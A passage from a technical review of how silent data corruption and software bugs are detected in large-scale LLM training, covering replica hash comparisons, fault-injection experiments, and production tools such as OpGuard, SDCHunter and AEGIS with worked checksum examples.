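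Repair by overwriting removes the evidence of a fault, as does the averaging of weights that Witbrock and Zagha proposed for GF11. A GPU that miscalculates one update a day could stay in the run indefinitely. Poolside's decay-factor bug would have caused repeated repairs, and unless someone counted them, the engineers might never have looked for the cause.

A repair that copies the majority value can spread an error. PCCL uses a ring all-reduce, in which a single transmission error can leave the correct value on only a minority of the computers. Such a repair would then overwrite the correct copies.

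Teams can keep most of the benefit of automatic repair if they save the evidence before the repair. According to Keiblinger and colleagues, a correct program should need to transfer state only when a computer has just joined. Teams should therefore investigate any other repair. Before overwriting anything, the program should save the tensors that differ and log the step, the computer and both hashes. One wrong number in a tensor suggests a hardware fault, while small differences throughout suggest a non-deterministic routine or a wrong setting. If the same computer needs a second repair, the team should take it out of the run until someone has tested it.

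### Normalization weights in BLOOM

The BLOOM run of 2022 had eight replicas, each split across 12 pipeline stages and 4 tensor-parallel ranks. The four ranks of a tensor-parallel group should have held identical normalization weights, but the engineers found that the weights differed.

The cause was a bug in the optimizer code, which failed to clip gradients on some tensor-parallel ranks. All eight replicas ran the same code, so ranks at the same tensor position had the same error in every replica. A comparison across replicas would have found eight matching copies at each position.

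Training continued without obvious harm because each rank learned its own version of the normalization weights. But a finished model can hold only one version, so the differences would have mattered once someone merged the four parts. Comparing hashes of these small tensors within each tensor-parallel group would have revealed the bug as soon as the first differently clipped update reached the weights.

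### A race in one part of an embedding table

Comparisons within a tensor-parallel group work only for tensors that the group duplicates. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in a tensor that tensor parallelism had split. The error occurred while ByteDance was training a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs. Each GPU in a tensor-parallel group held a different part of the embedding table.

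The routine that computes this table's gradients in the backward pass contained a race condition, so its result could depend on the timing of the GPU's threads. With certain rare token patterns, a few gradient values came out wrong on a single GPU, and the optimizer applied them to that GPU's part of the table. In the next forward pass, the GPU read the wrong weights, and the error spread through its tensor-parallel group and into later layers.

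Zhou and colleagues plot the faulty run against a correct one. The two have the same loss up to step 3,080. At step 3,081 the losses, both above 4, differ by 0.00001, and the gradient norms differ by less than 0.000002. Zhou and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which symptom alerted the engineers. Their introduction describes an alert on the gradient norm after more than 3,000 steps, but their summary of the bugs lists the gradient norm as clean and the loss as diverging.

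Experienced developers then spent five days repeating the run, changing settings and swapping GPU routines, without finding the cause. The symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers each time. The developers focused on the forward pass where a symptom appeared, but the race had occurred in the preceding backward pass.

A replica check would probably not have caught the bug, because the gradient was wrong before the averaging. Pinning the code would not have revealed it either, because the faulty routine came from PyTorch, which had contained the bug for seven years.

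### Comparing two runs operation by operation

OpGuard, the tool that found the race, looks for the first operation where a suspect run and a reference run produce different bits. The reference can be an older version of the program, a run with different settings, or a repeat of the same run. Both runs start from the same checkpoint, read the same data in the same order and use the same random numbers. OpGuard also fixes the order of additions in standard routines and in communication between GPUs. It does not control the timing of custom GPU routines, because a correct routine should produce the same bits regardless of timing.

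The comparison has three stages:

1. A short trial of both programs identifies the operations they have in common, such as a normalization or an attention block.
2. During the full runs, a small GPU routine computes a fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs by combining their elements with XOR, a bitwise operation.
3. Afterwards, OpGuard pairs up the fingerprints from the two runs, allowing for small differences in order, and reports the first pair that does not match.

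Since all the earlier pairs match, the fault is normally in the reported operation or just before it. Swapping two elements does not change a plain XOR, a weakness similar to that of an unweighted checksum.

The embedding bug reappeared around step 1,535 of a later run. An early version of OpGuard did not yet cover the faulty backward routine, so it reported the next operation that read the corrupted weights. The engineers had to add one line of code and run one more test to trace the fault from there.

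Zhou and colleagues applied OpGuard to 20 production failures and have reliable time records for 11. The table shows six of them.

| Fault | Search by hand | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Race in the embedding table's backward pass | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Hardware error that sent a token to the wrong group of experts | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| Missing synchronization in attention's backward pass | 4 days | 10 minutes |
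| Wrong assumption about memory layout in attention | 5 days | 5 minutes |
| Counting error in expert routing | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Overwritten step variable in the optimizer after a restart | 3 days | 5 minutes |

The times in the last column are engineers' estimates, and they cover only opening the results and confirming the fault, not running the job twice. The time saved is still large, especially for the hardware error. A single wrong bit had misrouted a token in the forward pass, but the program failed only in the backward pass, with an error about mismatched tensor sizes, so the engineers had little reason to suspect the routing.

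Nine of the 11 faults arose in the forward or backward pass, where comparing weights across replicas cannot reveal them. That proportion may not hold for faults in general, because engineers turned to OpGuard only after simpler methods had failed, so the sample favours faults that leave few traces.

OpGuard pinpointed fewer of the 20 faults when its comparisons were less exact. It pinpointed only 7 when Zhou and colleagues removed the determinism controls and accepted differences of up to 0.001, and 14 when they replaced the XOR with a simple sum. TTrace, which relies on numerical thresholds, flagged 11 of the 20 in a setup that Zhou and colleagues adapted for it, but missed the smallest corruptions. Reducing coverage had an even larger effect, as OpGuard pinpointed only 2 faults with 40 hand-placed measuring points instead of automatic ones.

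Exact results require some initial work. In a new model or on new hardware, engineers typically find 2 to 10 harmless differences, for example in padding that the model never uses. They check each one in two or three minutes and add a rule to ignore it.

Fingerprinting every operation slows training by about 80% to 95%, which is too much for continuous use. The standard debugging mode skips operations that the engineers trust, such as matrix multiplications, and slows training by 25% to 45%. A third mode checks only the points where GPUs communicate. It slows training by about 1% and runs alongside production jobs to look for defective hardware.

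This light mode has found 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which had passed the manufacturers' diagnostics before training. Stress tests afterwards confirmed the fault in every case. These cases and Poolside's machine are good evidence that checks are needed during a run even if the machines were tested before it. The stress tests only rule out false alarms, however. To estimate how many defective machines the check missed, ByteDance would also have to test machines that the check did not flag.

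Comparing two runs has blind spots of its own. If both contain the same deterministic bug, their fingerprints match. Both runs must also start from the same inputs. In one failure, a change in data preparation altered the input before it reached the model, so the first operation that OpGuard could compare was already wrong.

A smaller repeat run may also leave out the hardware that caused the failure. One failure in a run on 1,024 machines did not recur when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them.

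## Controlled experiments with faulty chips and injected errors

Production records contain only the errors that someone noticed. In an experiment, researchers can run the same training with and without errors and compare the results, which also reveals errors that leave all replicas identical. They can train on machines with real defects, which produce realistic errors but at times and places nobody controls. They can also inject errors by changing numbers on healthy machines, which is easy to control but requires guessing what a faulty chip would do.

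### Training on machines that failed their tests

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they computed wrong results. Some began to fail only after use in training. The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and ran the same training on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. All healthy machines produced bit-identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty machine.

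Each model ran on a single machine, with tensor parallelism across its accelerators. Errors accumulate during training, so the researchers measured them at three levels:

- **Submodules.** The program compared the two machines' results after each attention or feed-forward block, before the accelerators summed their partial outputs. It then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones, so that each block started from correct inputs.
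- **Optimizer steps.** The faulty machine ran the whole forward and backward pass alone. The program compared the gradients and, after the update, overwrote the faulty machine's weights.
- **Training periods.** The two machines trained separately, without any correction.

At the first level, 12 of the 15 machines made errors. Error rates ranged from 2.9% of the attention blocks' output values on the worst machine to about one value in 135 trillion on the mildest, which made errors only in the backward pass of the feed-forward blocks. Errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods. On four machines, the errors in at least one block and step averaged more than 1,000 times the correct values.

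These rates are probably too low because the constant comparisons reduced the load on the accelerators, and some defects appear only under heavy load. One machine rarely made errors in this test but produced a wrong gradient at every step in the next one.

At the second level, the researchers trained a model with the Llama 3 8B architecture for 2,500 steps. Even on the worst machine, the norm of the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of that of the correct gradient. On 12 machines it stayed below 2%. If the worst machine had been one of 16 replicas, averaging would have reduced its error to about 0.3% of a typical replica's gradient. All replicas would have applied this error, and a log of gradient norms would probably not have revealed it.

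### Weights that drift while the loss looks normal

When the machines trained without correction, every faulty machine had almost the same loss as the healthy one, but their weights moved steadily apart. One pair had identical weights for 450 steps, until the faulty machine made its first error and its weights began to drift quickly. Ma and colleagues plot the distances between weights but give no figures.

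Most machines' weights drifted at similar rates, although their error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. The researchers conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that training then amplifies the difference. A very rare error can therefore change the final weights about as much as a frequent one.

Drift is a poor measure of harm, however, since even shuffling the training data differently leads to different weights. To measure the effect on answers, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on six question-answering tasks. On CosmosQA, all but one of the faulty machines produced models that disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2% of questions, less than the 6.7% disagreement caused by reshuffling the data on a healthy machine. On ScienceQA, six faulty machines caused more disagreement than reshuffling did, up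 to 21.5% compared with 14.6%.

The exception on CosmosQA was a machine whose model scored zero, while the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. The loss had spiked near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Two other machines had spikes earlier in the same task and produced normal models. The machine that scored zero on CosmosQA also scored zero on RACE, but its models did well on the other four tasks.

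In a follow-up with 12 faulty machines, the same group tested which training conditions make errors more harmful. With a learning rate of 0.0005, the final loss on the worst machine was only 0.17% higher than on a healthy one. At ten times that rate, five machines did clearly worse and one run diverged. But when the group kept the high rate and started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, the worst machine's loss was only 0.05% higher. Errors were most harmful during warm-up, when the learning rate is still increasing. A team that can run extra checks for only part of training should probably run them during warm-up.

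The effect of a fault also depended on model size. One machine trained two smaller models normally but produced invalid numbers with a wider one. Neither skipping the affected steps nor limiting the size of individual gradient values saved that run.

The follow-up also used data parallelism within each machine and sharded the optimizer state as in ZeRO-1. Its results may therefore reflect wrong updates as well as wrong gradients, but they don't separate the two.

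### Checksums and a shadow replica

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a checksum could detect the errors inside matrix multiplications. If C = AB and w is a column of ones, then Cw contains the sums of C's rows, and it should equal A(Bw). The program reported an error if the two differed by more than rounding could cause.

The test flagged errors frequently on only one of the 15 machines. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: the errors were smaller than the rounding threshold, the extra work reduced the load on the chips and so caused fewer errors, or the errors occurred outside matrix multiplication. The last explanation would fit ByteDance's finding that the units for complex functions fail more often than Tensor Cores. The test also required 32-bit arithmetic, because in BF16 it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

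The researchers therefore recommend repeating calculations on an added shadow replica. At each step, it would process the same batch as one of the regular replicas, taking each in turn, and compare the two gradients before averaging. In a run with 16 replicas, this would add about 6% to the hardware and test each replica once every 16 steps. It would soon find a machine that constantly makes errors, but it would have only a one-in-16 chance of catching an error that lasts a single step.

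### Injecting errors into matrix multiplications

Altenbernd and colleagues injected controlled errors on a healthy GPU. Their tool flipped chosen bits in one input of a selected matrix-multiply instruction just before the instruction ran, and restored the input immediately afterwards. The wrong result then spread through the rest of the calculation as a real arithmetic error would. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on a single GPU.

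In tests on the smallest model, only bit flips in a number's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, measurably affected the loss. Errors in the backward pass did far more harm than errors in the forward pass. As on the real faulty machines, the weights could change without visibly affecting the loss. When the tests compared errors in different bits and matrix multiplications, every run ended with weights different from those of the error-free run, but most had a nearly normal loss.

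The effect also depended on how often errors occurred. The researchers repeatedly flipped one especially harmful bit in the backward pass for 1,000 steps. The loss ended at 7.38 with errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step in ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand, the same as without errors.

### A detector based on the size of updates

Altenbernd and colleagues then built a detector for harmful errors. It uses the two running averages that the AdamW optimizer keeps for each weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Apart from a small correction early in training and a separate term that shrinks the weights, AdamW changes each weight by

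U = η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The detector computes the root mean square of U for each group of weights and takes the largest result, Rₜ, as the size of the update at step t. It also records Gₜ, the gradient norm before clipping. It then calculates how much each has changed since the previous step:

ΔRₜ = |Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁|

ΔGₜ = max(0, Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁)

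The detector flags the step if

ΔRₜ > μ / (α · √ΔGₜ),

where μ is the average of ΔR during warm-up and α sets the sensitivity. The researchers chose α = 0.05. If the gradient norm rises by 1, the detector then flags a change in update size of more than 20 times the average. If the norm rises by 100, twice the average is enough. The detector also flags any step with an infinite or invalid gradient norm.

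When the detector flags a step, the program recomputes it. To test this, the researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps and, about once every 100 steps, injected an error that lasted one to five steps. The table shows the final loss.

| Model | No errors | Errors | Errors, with flagged steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
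| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, the runs ended at losses that error-free runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. The detector added about 1% to the running time and gave no false alarms in the error-free runs.

The complete recovery is a best case, because the researchers switched off the injector during recomputation. A chip with a permanent defect could make the same error again. The researchers also injected these errors into the calculations where errors had done the most harm, and such errors are easier to detect than subtle ones.

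The formula also implies that the detector can't flag a step if the gradient norm doesn't rise, however much the update size changes, because ΔGₜ is then zero and the threshold becomes infinite. An error in the optimizer step doesn't affect that step's gradient norm, so the detector could flag it only if the norm happened to rise for another reason. It would also miss an error in subtracting a correct U from the weight. The detector therefore checks the gradient and does not close the blind spot in a sharded optimizer.

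### Running the detector before or after averaging

In data-parallel training, each worker can run the detector on its own gradient, or all workers can run it on the averaged gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues describe both options but tested neither because they used only one GPU.

If the detector runs before averaging, the error is still at full size. When it flags a step, the worker can repeat its calculation before the error reaches the others, and the engineers know which device to test. But each worker can raise false alarms. If each of 1,000 workers raises one every 10,000 steps on average, nearly one step in ten will have a false alarm, and all the other workers must wait while one repeats its step.

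After averaging, all workers have the same gradient and make the same decision, so false alarms don't multiply with the number of workers. But averaging shrinks the error, which makes it harder to detect. An alarm also doesn't identify the faulty device, so every replica has to repeat the step.

The choice also depends on how the run stores its optimizer state. To calculate U from its own gradient, a worker needs m and v for every weight in that gradient, but under ZeRO it doesn't have them all. The detector is therefore easier to run after averaging, when each worker can check its own shard and the workers can compare their largest values.

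### Errors that fade and errors that last

Neither of the experiments on single machines or GPUs measured how an error spreads between replicas. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) used data parallelism in *TrainSDC*, with six GPUs in the main tests. They first looked for the most vulnerable parts of two models with about 130 million parameters. In 1% of training steps, they chose 100,000 numbers in the output of one component on one rank and flipped four random bits in each.

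The location of an error mattered most in the forward pass. In attention, queries and keys determine how strongly tokens influence each other, and values carry the content. Errors in queries and keys had little immediate effect on the loss but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors in values and feed-forward blocks caused larger jumps in the loss that mostly faded. In the backward pass, errors in most components did similar damage.

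Xia and colleagues therefore combined three protections:

- **Repeating the query and key calculations.** Each rank computes queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results. If they differ, the program repeats the whole step before updating the weights.
- **Comparing growth across ranks.** In selected layers, each rank measures how much the attention and feed-forward blocks change the overall size of the token vectors. An alarm goes off if one rank's result is far from the median of the others. Ranks process different text, so this needs a threshold instead of an exact match.
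- **Scaling the gradients.** The program multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. This leaves the correct update unchanged but makes many bit flips less harmful. For example, a gradient of about one millionth has a zero in the exponent bit worth 16, so flipping that bit makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the bit is a one, and flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller.

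The main tests used the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows results for injections that each changed only ten numbers. Weight drift is the distance between a run's weights and those of an error-free run, relative to the size of the error-free weights.

| | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in final loss, unprotected | 0.0172 | 0.0230 |
| Increase in final loss, protected | about 0 | about 0 |
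| Weight drift, unprotected | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| Weight drift, protected | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Extra time per step | 1.65% | 6.76% |

When each injection changed 100,000 numbers, the unprotected runs failed with invalid numbers, while the protected runs ended with a loss about 0.0006 above normal.

The unprotected drift of 0.69% is the most direct measurement of what a replica check would miss. Xia and colleagues never changed the weights or optimizer state directly, so the errors could reach the weights only through the averaged gradient. All six copies should therefore have drifted together, and their hashes would have matched throughout.

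The forward-pass alarms caught every error in the protected query and key calculations. When ten numbers were changed, however, they caught only 41% to 43% of all forward-pass errors. Much of the benefit came from scaling the gradients, which on its own reduced the increase in Llama's final loss to 0.0003. These results are also a best case, because the program repeated flagged steps without injecting errors. A permanently defective circuit could also make the same error in both query calculations, and the fingerprints would then match.

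Xia and colleagues also tested the update-based detector from the previous experiment. On Llama, it reduced the increase in final loss from 0.0172 to 0.0108 with ten changed numbers per injection. With 100,000 changed numbers, it prevented the breakdown and limited the increase to 0.0054. This suggests that it works better on large errors than on small ones. It added 11% to 12% to the step time, far more than the 1% that Altenbernd and colleagues measured, so a team would need to measure the slowdown in its own software.

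### Different gradients behind identical weights

Workers can also behave differently without any hardware fault. In *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators. All workers used the same random seed in the first run, one worker had a different seed in the second, and every worker had its own seed in the third. They recorded each worker's loss and its gradient norm before averaging.

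The workers' losses and gradient norms were further apart when the seeds differed more. The all-reduce still gave every worker the same averaged gradient, so their weights stayed equal. The researchers present these results as curves, without summary numbers. They also report that the gradients pointed in less similar directions, but they plot only the losses and norms.

The seeds controlled the order of the data, so this experiment tests the blind spot for shared data and settings. Normally, the program shuffles all examples into one order and gives each of the eight workers a different eighth. If each worker shuffled separately and took a random eighth, some examples would go to several workers, and about a third would go unused in each pass through the data.

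Monitoring the spread of losses and norms adds little overhead and could alert engineers to such a mistake. But the spread is never zero, because workers process different text, and Li and colleagues didn't test how reliably a threshold would separate faults from normal variation. A log of sequence hashes would reveal the repeated examples directly.

### Errors that no experiment has isolated

Injection results apply better to real hardware when the injected errors resemble real ones. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and used the resulting error patterns in 7,664 training runs. One defect in a Tensor Core flipped the same bit throughout small square patches of a matrix, and another in cache memory corrupted a whole row. These patterns differ greatly from randomly scattered bit flips. The models withstood rare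 errors, but for some circuits and number formats, defects made training diverge even at moderate error rates.

The table shows which blind spot each experiment tests.

| Experiment | Source of errors | Hardware | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Real defects | One machine | Before averaging; possibly the optimizer step |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Bit flips in matrix multiplication | One GPU | Before averaging |
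| Xia and colleagues | Bit flips in component outputs and their gradients | Six GPUs | Before averaging, including the spread to other replicas |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Simulated permanent defects | One faulty GPU in a distributed run | Before averaging |
| Li and colleagues | Different random seeds | Eight accelerators | Shared data and settings |

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that errors can enter before the averaging and change the weights with little or no visible effect on the loss. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in large runs, because the largest model had 8 billion parameters and most of the injected errors occurred far more often than the one every week or two that Google reported.

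Few experiments have tested errors in the optimizer step. In a comparison of five studies of errors in language models, Tyagi and colleagues list only one, by Yu and colleagues, that injected errors into optimizer state. None of the experiments in the table isolates a wrong update that its owner sends to all ranks, or tests full sharding. Those blind spots are inferred from how the algorithms work.

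A team can test its own sharded optimizer on a small model by changing one updated master weight before the owner sends out the new weights, then running the replica check and repeating the update on a second rank. The replica check should find that the copies match, even though the repeated update should give a different value from the one the owner sent.

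## Production deployments: replaying a batch and checking inside one accelerator

A replica check cannot test the forward and backward passes, because each replica processes different text. In July 2026, ByteDance engineers and their university partners described two systems that test these passes in production. SDCHunter, by Zheng and colleagues, runs the same text through two halves of a cluster and compares the results. AEGIS (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*) compares calculations within a single GPU and needs no second copy of the model. Google and the Chinese company Meituan have described similar but simpler checks.

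### Why the same text makes errors comparable

In the earlier example with four ranks, a fault on rank 2 changed a gradient from 0.08 to 0.48, and no other rank had processed the same text. Suppose instead that the ranks form two halves, and each half processes the same two texts:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| First half | rank 0: 0.10 | rank 1: 0.12 |
| Second half | rank 2: 0.50 | rank 3: 0.12 |

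Ranks 0 and 2 start from the same weights, and deterministic training makes healthy chips produce the same bits from the same input, so one of the two must be wrong. If each half then averages its own gradients, the first half gets 0.11 and the second 0.31. Comparing these averages would still reveal an error but not which rank made it, so it is better to compare before averaging.

Running every batch twice would halve the speed of training, so ByteDance replays only a short stretch of a run, after something has gone wrong. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes an earlier method, dual-phase replay, and its significant overhead. As Lei and colleagues explain, this method divides the cluster in two ways and runs the same job on each part. With 16 machines in a four-by-four grid, for example, a fault that appears in the second row and the third column points to a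 single machine. The method works only if the fault appears in both replays. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU makes a visible error in one step in 10,000, finding it this way takes almost three times as much computation as the whole training run.

### How SDCHunter finds a defective GPU

Synthetic stress tests, which run generic calculations such as large matrix multiplications, missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Many defects cause errors only in certain routines or with certain numbers. One GPU that Zheng and colleagues examined made errors in 32-bit matrix multiplication only when the inputs fell within particular ranges. SDCHunter therefore replays the job that triggered the alarm, using its original data.

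The alarm can be a loss spike, a crash or a loss that falls more slowly than expected. The diagnosis then has two phases. The first finds the faulty replica:

1. The program reloads the latest checkpoint and divides the replicas into two halves. The tensor- and pipeline-parallel layout stays the same, as does the order of communication.
2. Both halves process the same batches from the period before the alarm. At ByteDance, this takes fewer than 100 steps.
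3. Each replica hashes the activations and gradients that its pipeline stages send to one another. The program compares these hashes between the two halves.
4. If two replicas disagree and there is no majority, healthy spare machines repeat the calculation to show which one is wrong.
5. The program removes the faulty replica's machines from the run, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint.

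In the second phase, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect replica and on a healthy one, this time hashing the intermediate results layer by layer. The first mismatch identifies the tensor, the routine that produced it and the GPU that ran the routine. Engineers then confirm the defect by replaying the same calculation many times. The main run resumes within an hour of the alarm, and the second phase takes up to another hour on machines that the run no longer uses.

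The replay has to preserve the order in which gradients are added, as well as the data and random numbers. That order can change if a network card fails and the communication library chooses a different route, so SDCHunter fixes the algorithm and the number of communication channels. It also avoids testing a smaller version of the job, because the software might choose other routines for it. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, moving a job between 64 and 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

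### The cost of hashing more results

More frequent hashing locates a fault more precisely but slows the job. Zheng and colleagues compared three levels:

| Where the program hashes results | Slowdown | Coverage | What a mismatch identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs communicate | 4.3% | 5.65% | the GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | the GPU and, roughly, the routine |
| After each GPU routine | 683.9% | 73.8% | the GPU, routine and tensor |

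The level with the least overhead can work despite its low coverage because a wrong value usually changes the results computed from it, so an error in the middle of a pipeline stage can still alter the hash at the end of that stage. In tests, SDCHunter detected 91% of injected errors, on average three steps after they occurred. Rounding or normalization may have removed the missed errors before they reached a hash. Monitoring the loss detected only 16% of the injected errors, and monitoring the gradient norm 17%, both with an average delay of more than 100 steps.

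SDCHunter slowed training by 1.1% to 3.9% in tests with models of 50 and 150 billion parameters on 128 and 512 GPUs. The first phase therefore adds little time beyond the replay.

Heavy monitoring can also hide the defect. When Zheng and colleagues added many measurements to the software on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing. Ma and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in their experiments with faulty machines. This is a good reason to start with light hashing and save detailed comparison for a few suspect machines.

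### What SDCHunter can miss

Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time they submitted their paper, and that it covered all the confirmed defective GPUs in their production records. This coverage gives little information about how many it missed, because a GPU that no method detected would not be in those records. The coverage figures for the other methods, such as 17.5% and 37.5%, are all consistent with a total of 40 GPUs, so the methods may have been compared on the same 40 that SDCHunter found.

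A bigger limitation is that SDCHunter replays a batch only after an alarm. Monitoring the loss and gradient norm would have flagged only 25% of the known defective GPUs, so a team relying on those alarms alone would never start most of the necessary replays.

The fault must also recur during the replay. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked in six of them, at different steps. The rarest defects appeared in as few as one in 100 million replays of the calculation that had triggered the alarm. A replay of fewer than 100 steps would be very unlikely to catch these defects, so longer offline tests presumably found them.

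SDCHunter needs at least one half of the cluster to be healthy, or the spare machines to provide a correct result. Zheng and colleagues expect this to hold because they assume hardware faults are independent. Like OpGuard, it misses errors in a checkpoint or code that both sides share.

In mixture-of-experts models, ByteDance fuses the experts' computation and communication into single GPU routines to save time. SDCHunter cannot read the intermediate results inside these routines. A wrong result can still change the hash at the next pipeline boundary and so show which replica produced it, but the first phase can't narrow the search to one group of experts.

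Zheng and colleagues don't describe how the optimizer runs during the replay. If each half averages its own gradients and updates its own weights, a wrong update in one half will make its later results differ from the other half's. The replay would then also test a sharded optimizer, which an ordinary replica check cannot do.

Testing GPUs once before deployment cannot replace these replays. Only 25% of the confirmed cases appeared during initial tests, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Error rates usually rose once a GPU began to fail. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance in the computing circuits.

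### A checksum for matrix multiplication

AEGIS does not wait for an alarm. It runs throughout training and looks for relationships that correct results must satisfy. One is the row-sum checksum that Ma and colleagues had tested. For a matrix product C = AB and a column of ones **1**, the order of multiplication makes no difference in exact arithmetic, so

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product and its row sums are:

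| | First column | Second column | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row of AB | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Second row of AB | 43 | 50 | 93 |

The other side of the equation gives the same sums without using the product. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two numbers gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault changes the 50 in the product to 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93.

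This test takes much less computation than repeating the product. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 69 billion multiplications, while multiplying A by the row sums of B takes about 17 million. Like the checksum for an all-reduce, the test relies on linearity, and errors within a row can cancel out.

### Why the checksum needs 32-bit sums

Rounding makes this test difficult in BF16, as Ma and colleagues found on healthy machines. The GPU's Tensor Cores multiply BF16 numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic. The GPU rounds only the finished sum to BF16 before storing it. A checksum of the stored results therefore includes a rounding error from every number in the row.

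For example, BF16 values just below 1,000 are 4 apart, so rounding can change each result by up to 2. In a row of 4,096 such results, these errors typically change the sum by about 74, so a fault that changes one result by 20 would go unnoticed. In 32-bit format, neighbouring values of that size are only about 0.00006 apart.

AEGIS sums the 32-bit values in each row inside the GPU, before the final rounding. Lei and colleagues compared this with a checksum of the BF16 results by injecting errors of various sizes. When an error was as large as the typical checksum difference in 32-bit arithmetic, the 32-bit version detected 98% of cases and the BF16 version detected none. The BF16 version detected every error only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. In production, ByteDance never managed to locate a fault with checksums of BF16 results.

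Not every team can make this change. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that most matrix multiplications in training run in closed libraries from hardware vendors, which teams cannot modify. Teams that rely on these libraries see only the rounded results.

### Confirming an alarm on the same GPU

Even with 32-bit sums, a large checksum difference does not prove that a fault occurred, so AEGIS checks it later with an exact comparison. When a difference exceeds a threshold set from recent differences, AEGIS saves the row of A with the largest difference and the matching row of C. The matrix B usually contains model weights, which are still in memory, so AEGIS can recalculate the row of C and compare it with the saved one bit by bit.

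These recalculations run mainly while a pipeline stage is waiting for data from its neighbours. AEGIS also reserves a short period at the end of each step for any that remain. Separating the initial check from the recalculation allows a fairly sensitive threshold, since a false suspicion uses only a little idle time.

Like any repetition on the same chip, this comparison misses a defect that produces the same wrong row both times. Recalculating a single row on different circuits from the original multiplication would help, but this is not guaranteed.

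A separate warning system covers some of these cases. At the end of each step, the data-parallel ranks exchange their checksum differences, and AEGIS issues a warning if one rank's difference is far above the 90th percentile, for example a million times larger. The ranks process different text, but their normal rounding errors should be similar in size, so AEGIS can roughly compare replicas without running the same batch twice.

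### A checksum for attention

Attention mixes information from different tokens. A matrix P contains the weights that determine how much each token takes from the others, and the softmax function makes each row of P add up to 1. The output is O = PV, where V contains the tokens' value vectors.

In the backward pass, the GPU receives dO, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and calculates the gradient for V:

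dV = PᵀdO,

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying on the left by **1**ᵀ, a row of ones, adds up each column:

**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀPᵀdO = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO.

The last step works because P**1** contains the row sums of P, which are all 1. So each column of dV must have the same sum as the corresponding column of dO. Attention divides each token's gradient among other tokens without changing the total.

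Suppose P has the rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and dO has the rows (2, 4) and (8, 4). Then dV has the rows (4, 5) and (6, 3). The columns of dO and dV both add up to 10 and 8. If a fault changes the weight 0.75 to 0.5, the second row of dV becomes (4, 2) and the column sums of dV fall to 8 and 7.

This test also covers some of the work that produces P. FlashAttention, a widely used attention routine, recalculates P in the backward pass instead of keeping it from the forward pass, using a stored value for each row to make the weights add up to 1. If either the stored value or the recalculation is wrong, the weights usually don't add up to 1 and the test detects the error.

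The test misses errors in P that preserve its row sums. If the second row of P becomes (0.5, 0.5), dV is wrong but its columns still add up to 10 and 8. The test also misses errors already present in the incoming dO, and it does not check the gradients for queries and keys.

### Fingerprints of repeated calculations

To save memory, many training programs discard some activations after the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. AEGIS computes an XOR fingerprint of the results each time and compares the fingerprints. With deterministic routines, a healthy GPU must produce identical bits, so this comparison needs no threshold. It also covers operations that the two checksums do not, such as normalization.

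When the program recalculates several operations in sequence, AEGIS fingerprints only the last result, because errors in earlier operations normally carry through to it. It also uses fingerprints inside FlashAttention, which calculates the attention weights in both the forward and backward passes.

The fingerprints also revealed a memory fault. A GPU stored a 32-bit value during the forward pass, and one bit had changed by the time the backward pass read it. Error-correcting memory did not report the error, so hashing stored values can be useful even though such faults seem rare at ByteDance.

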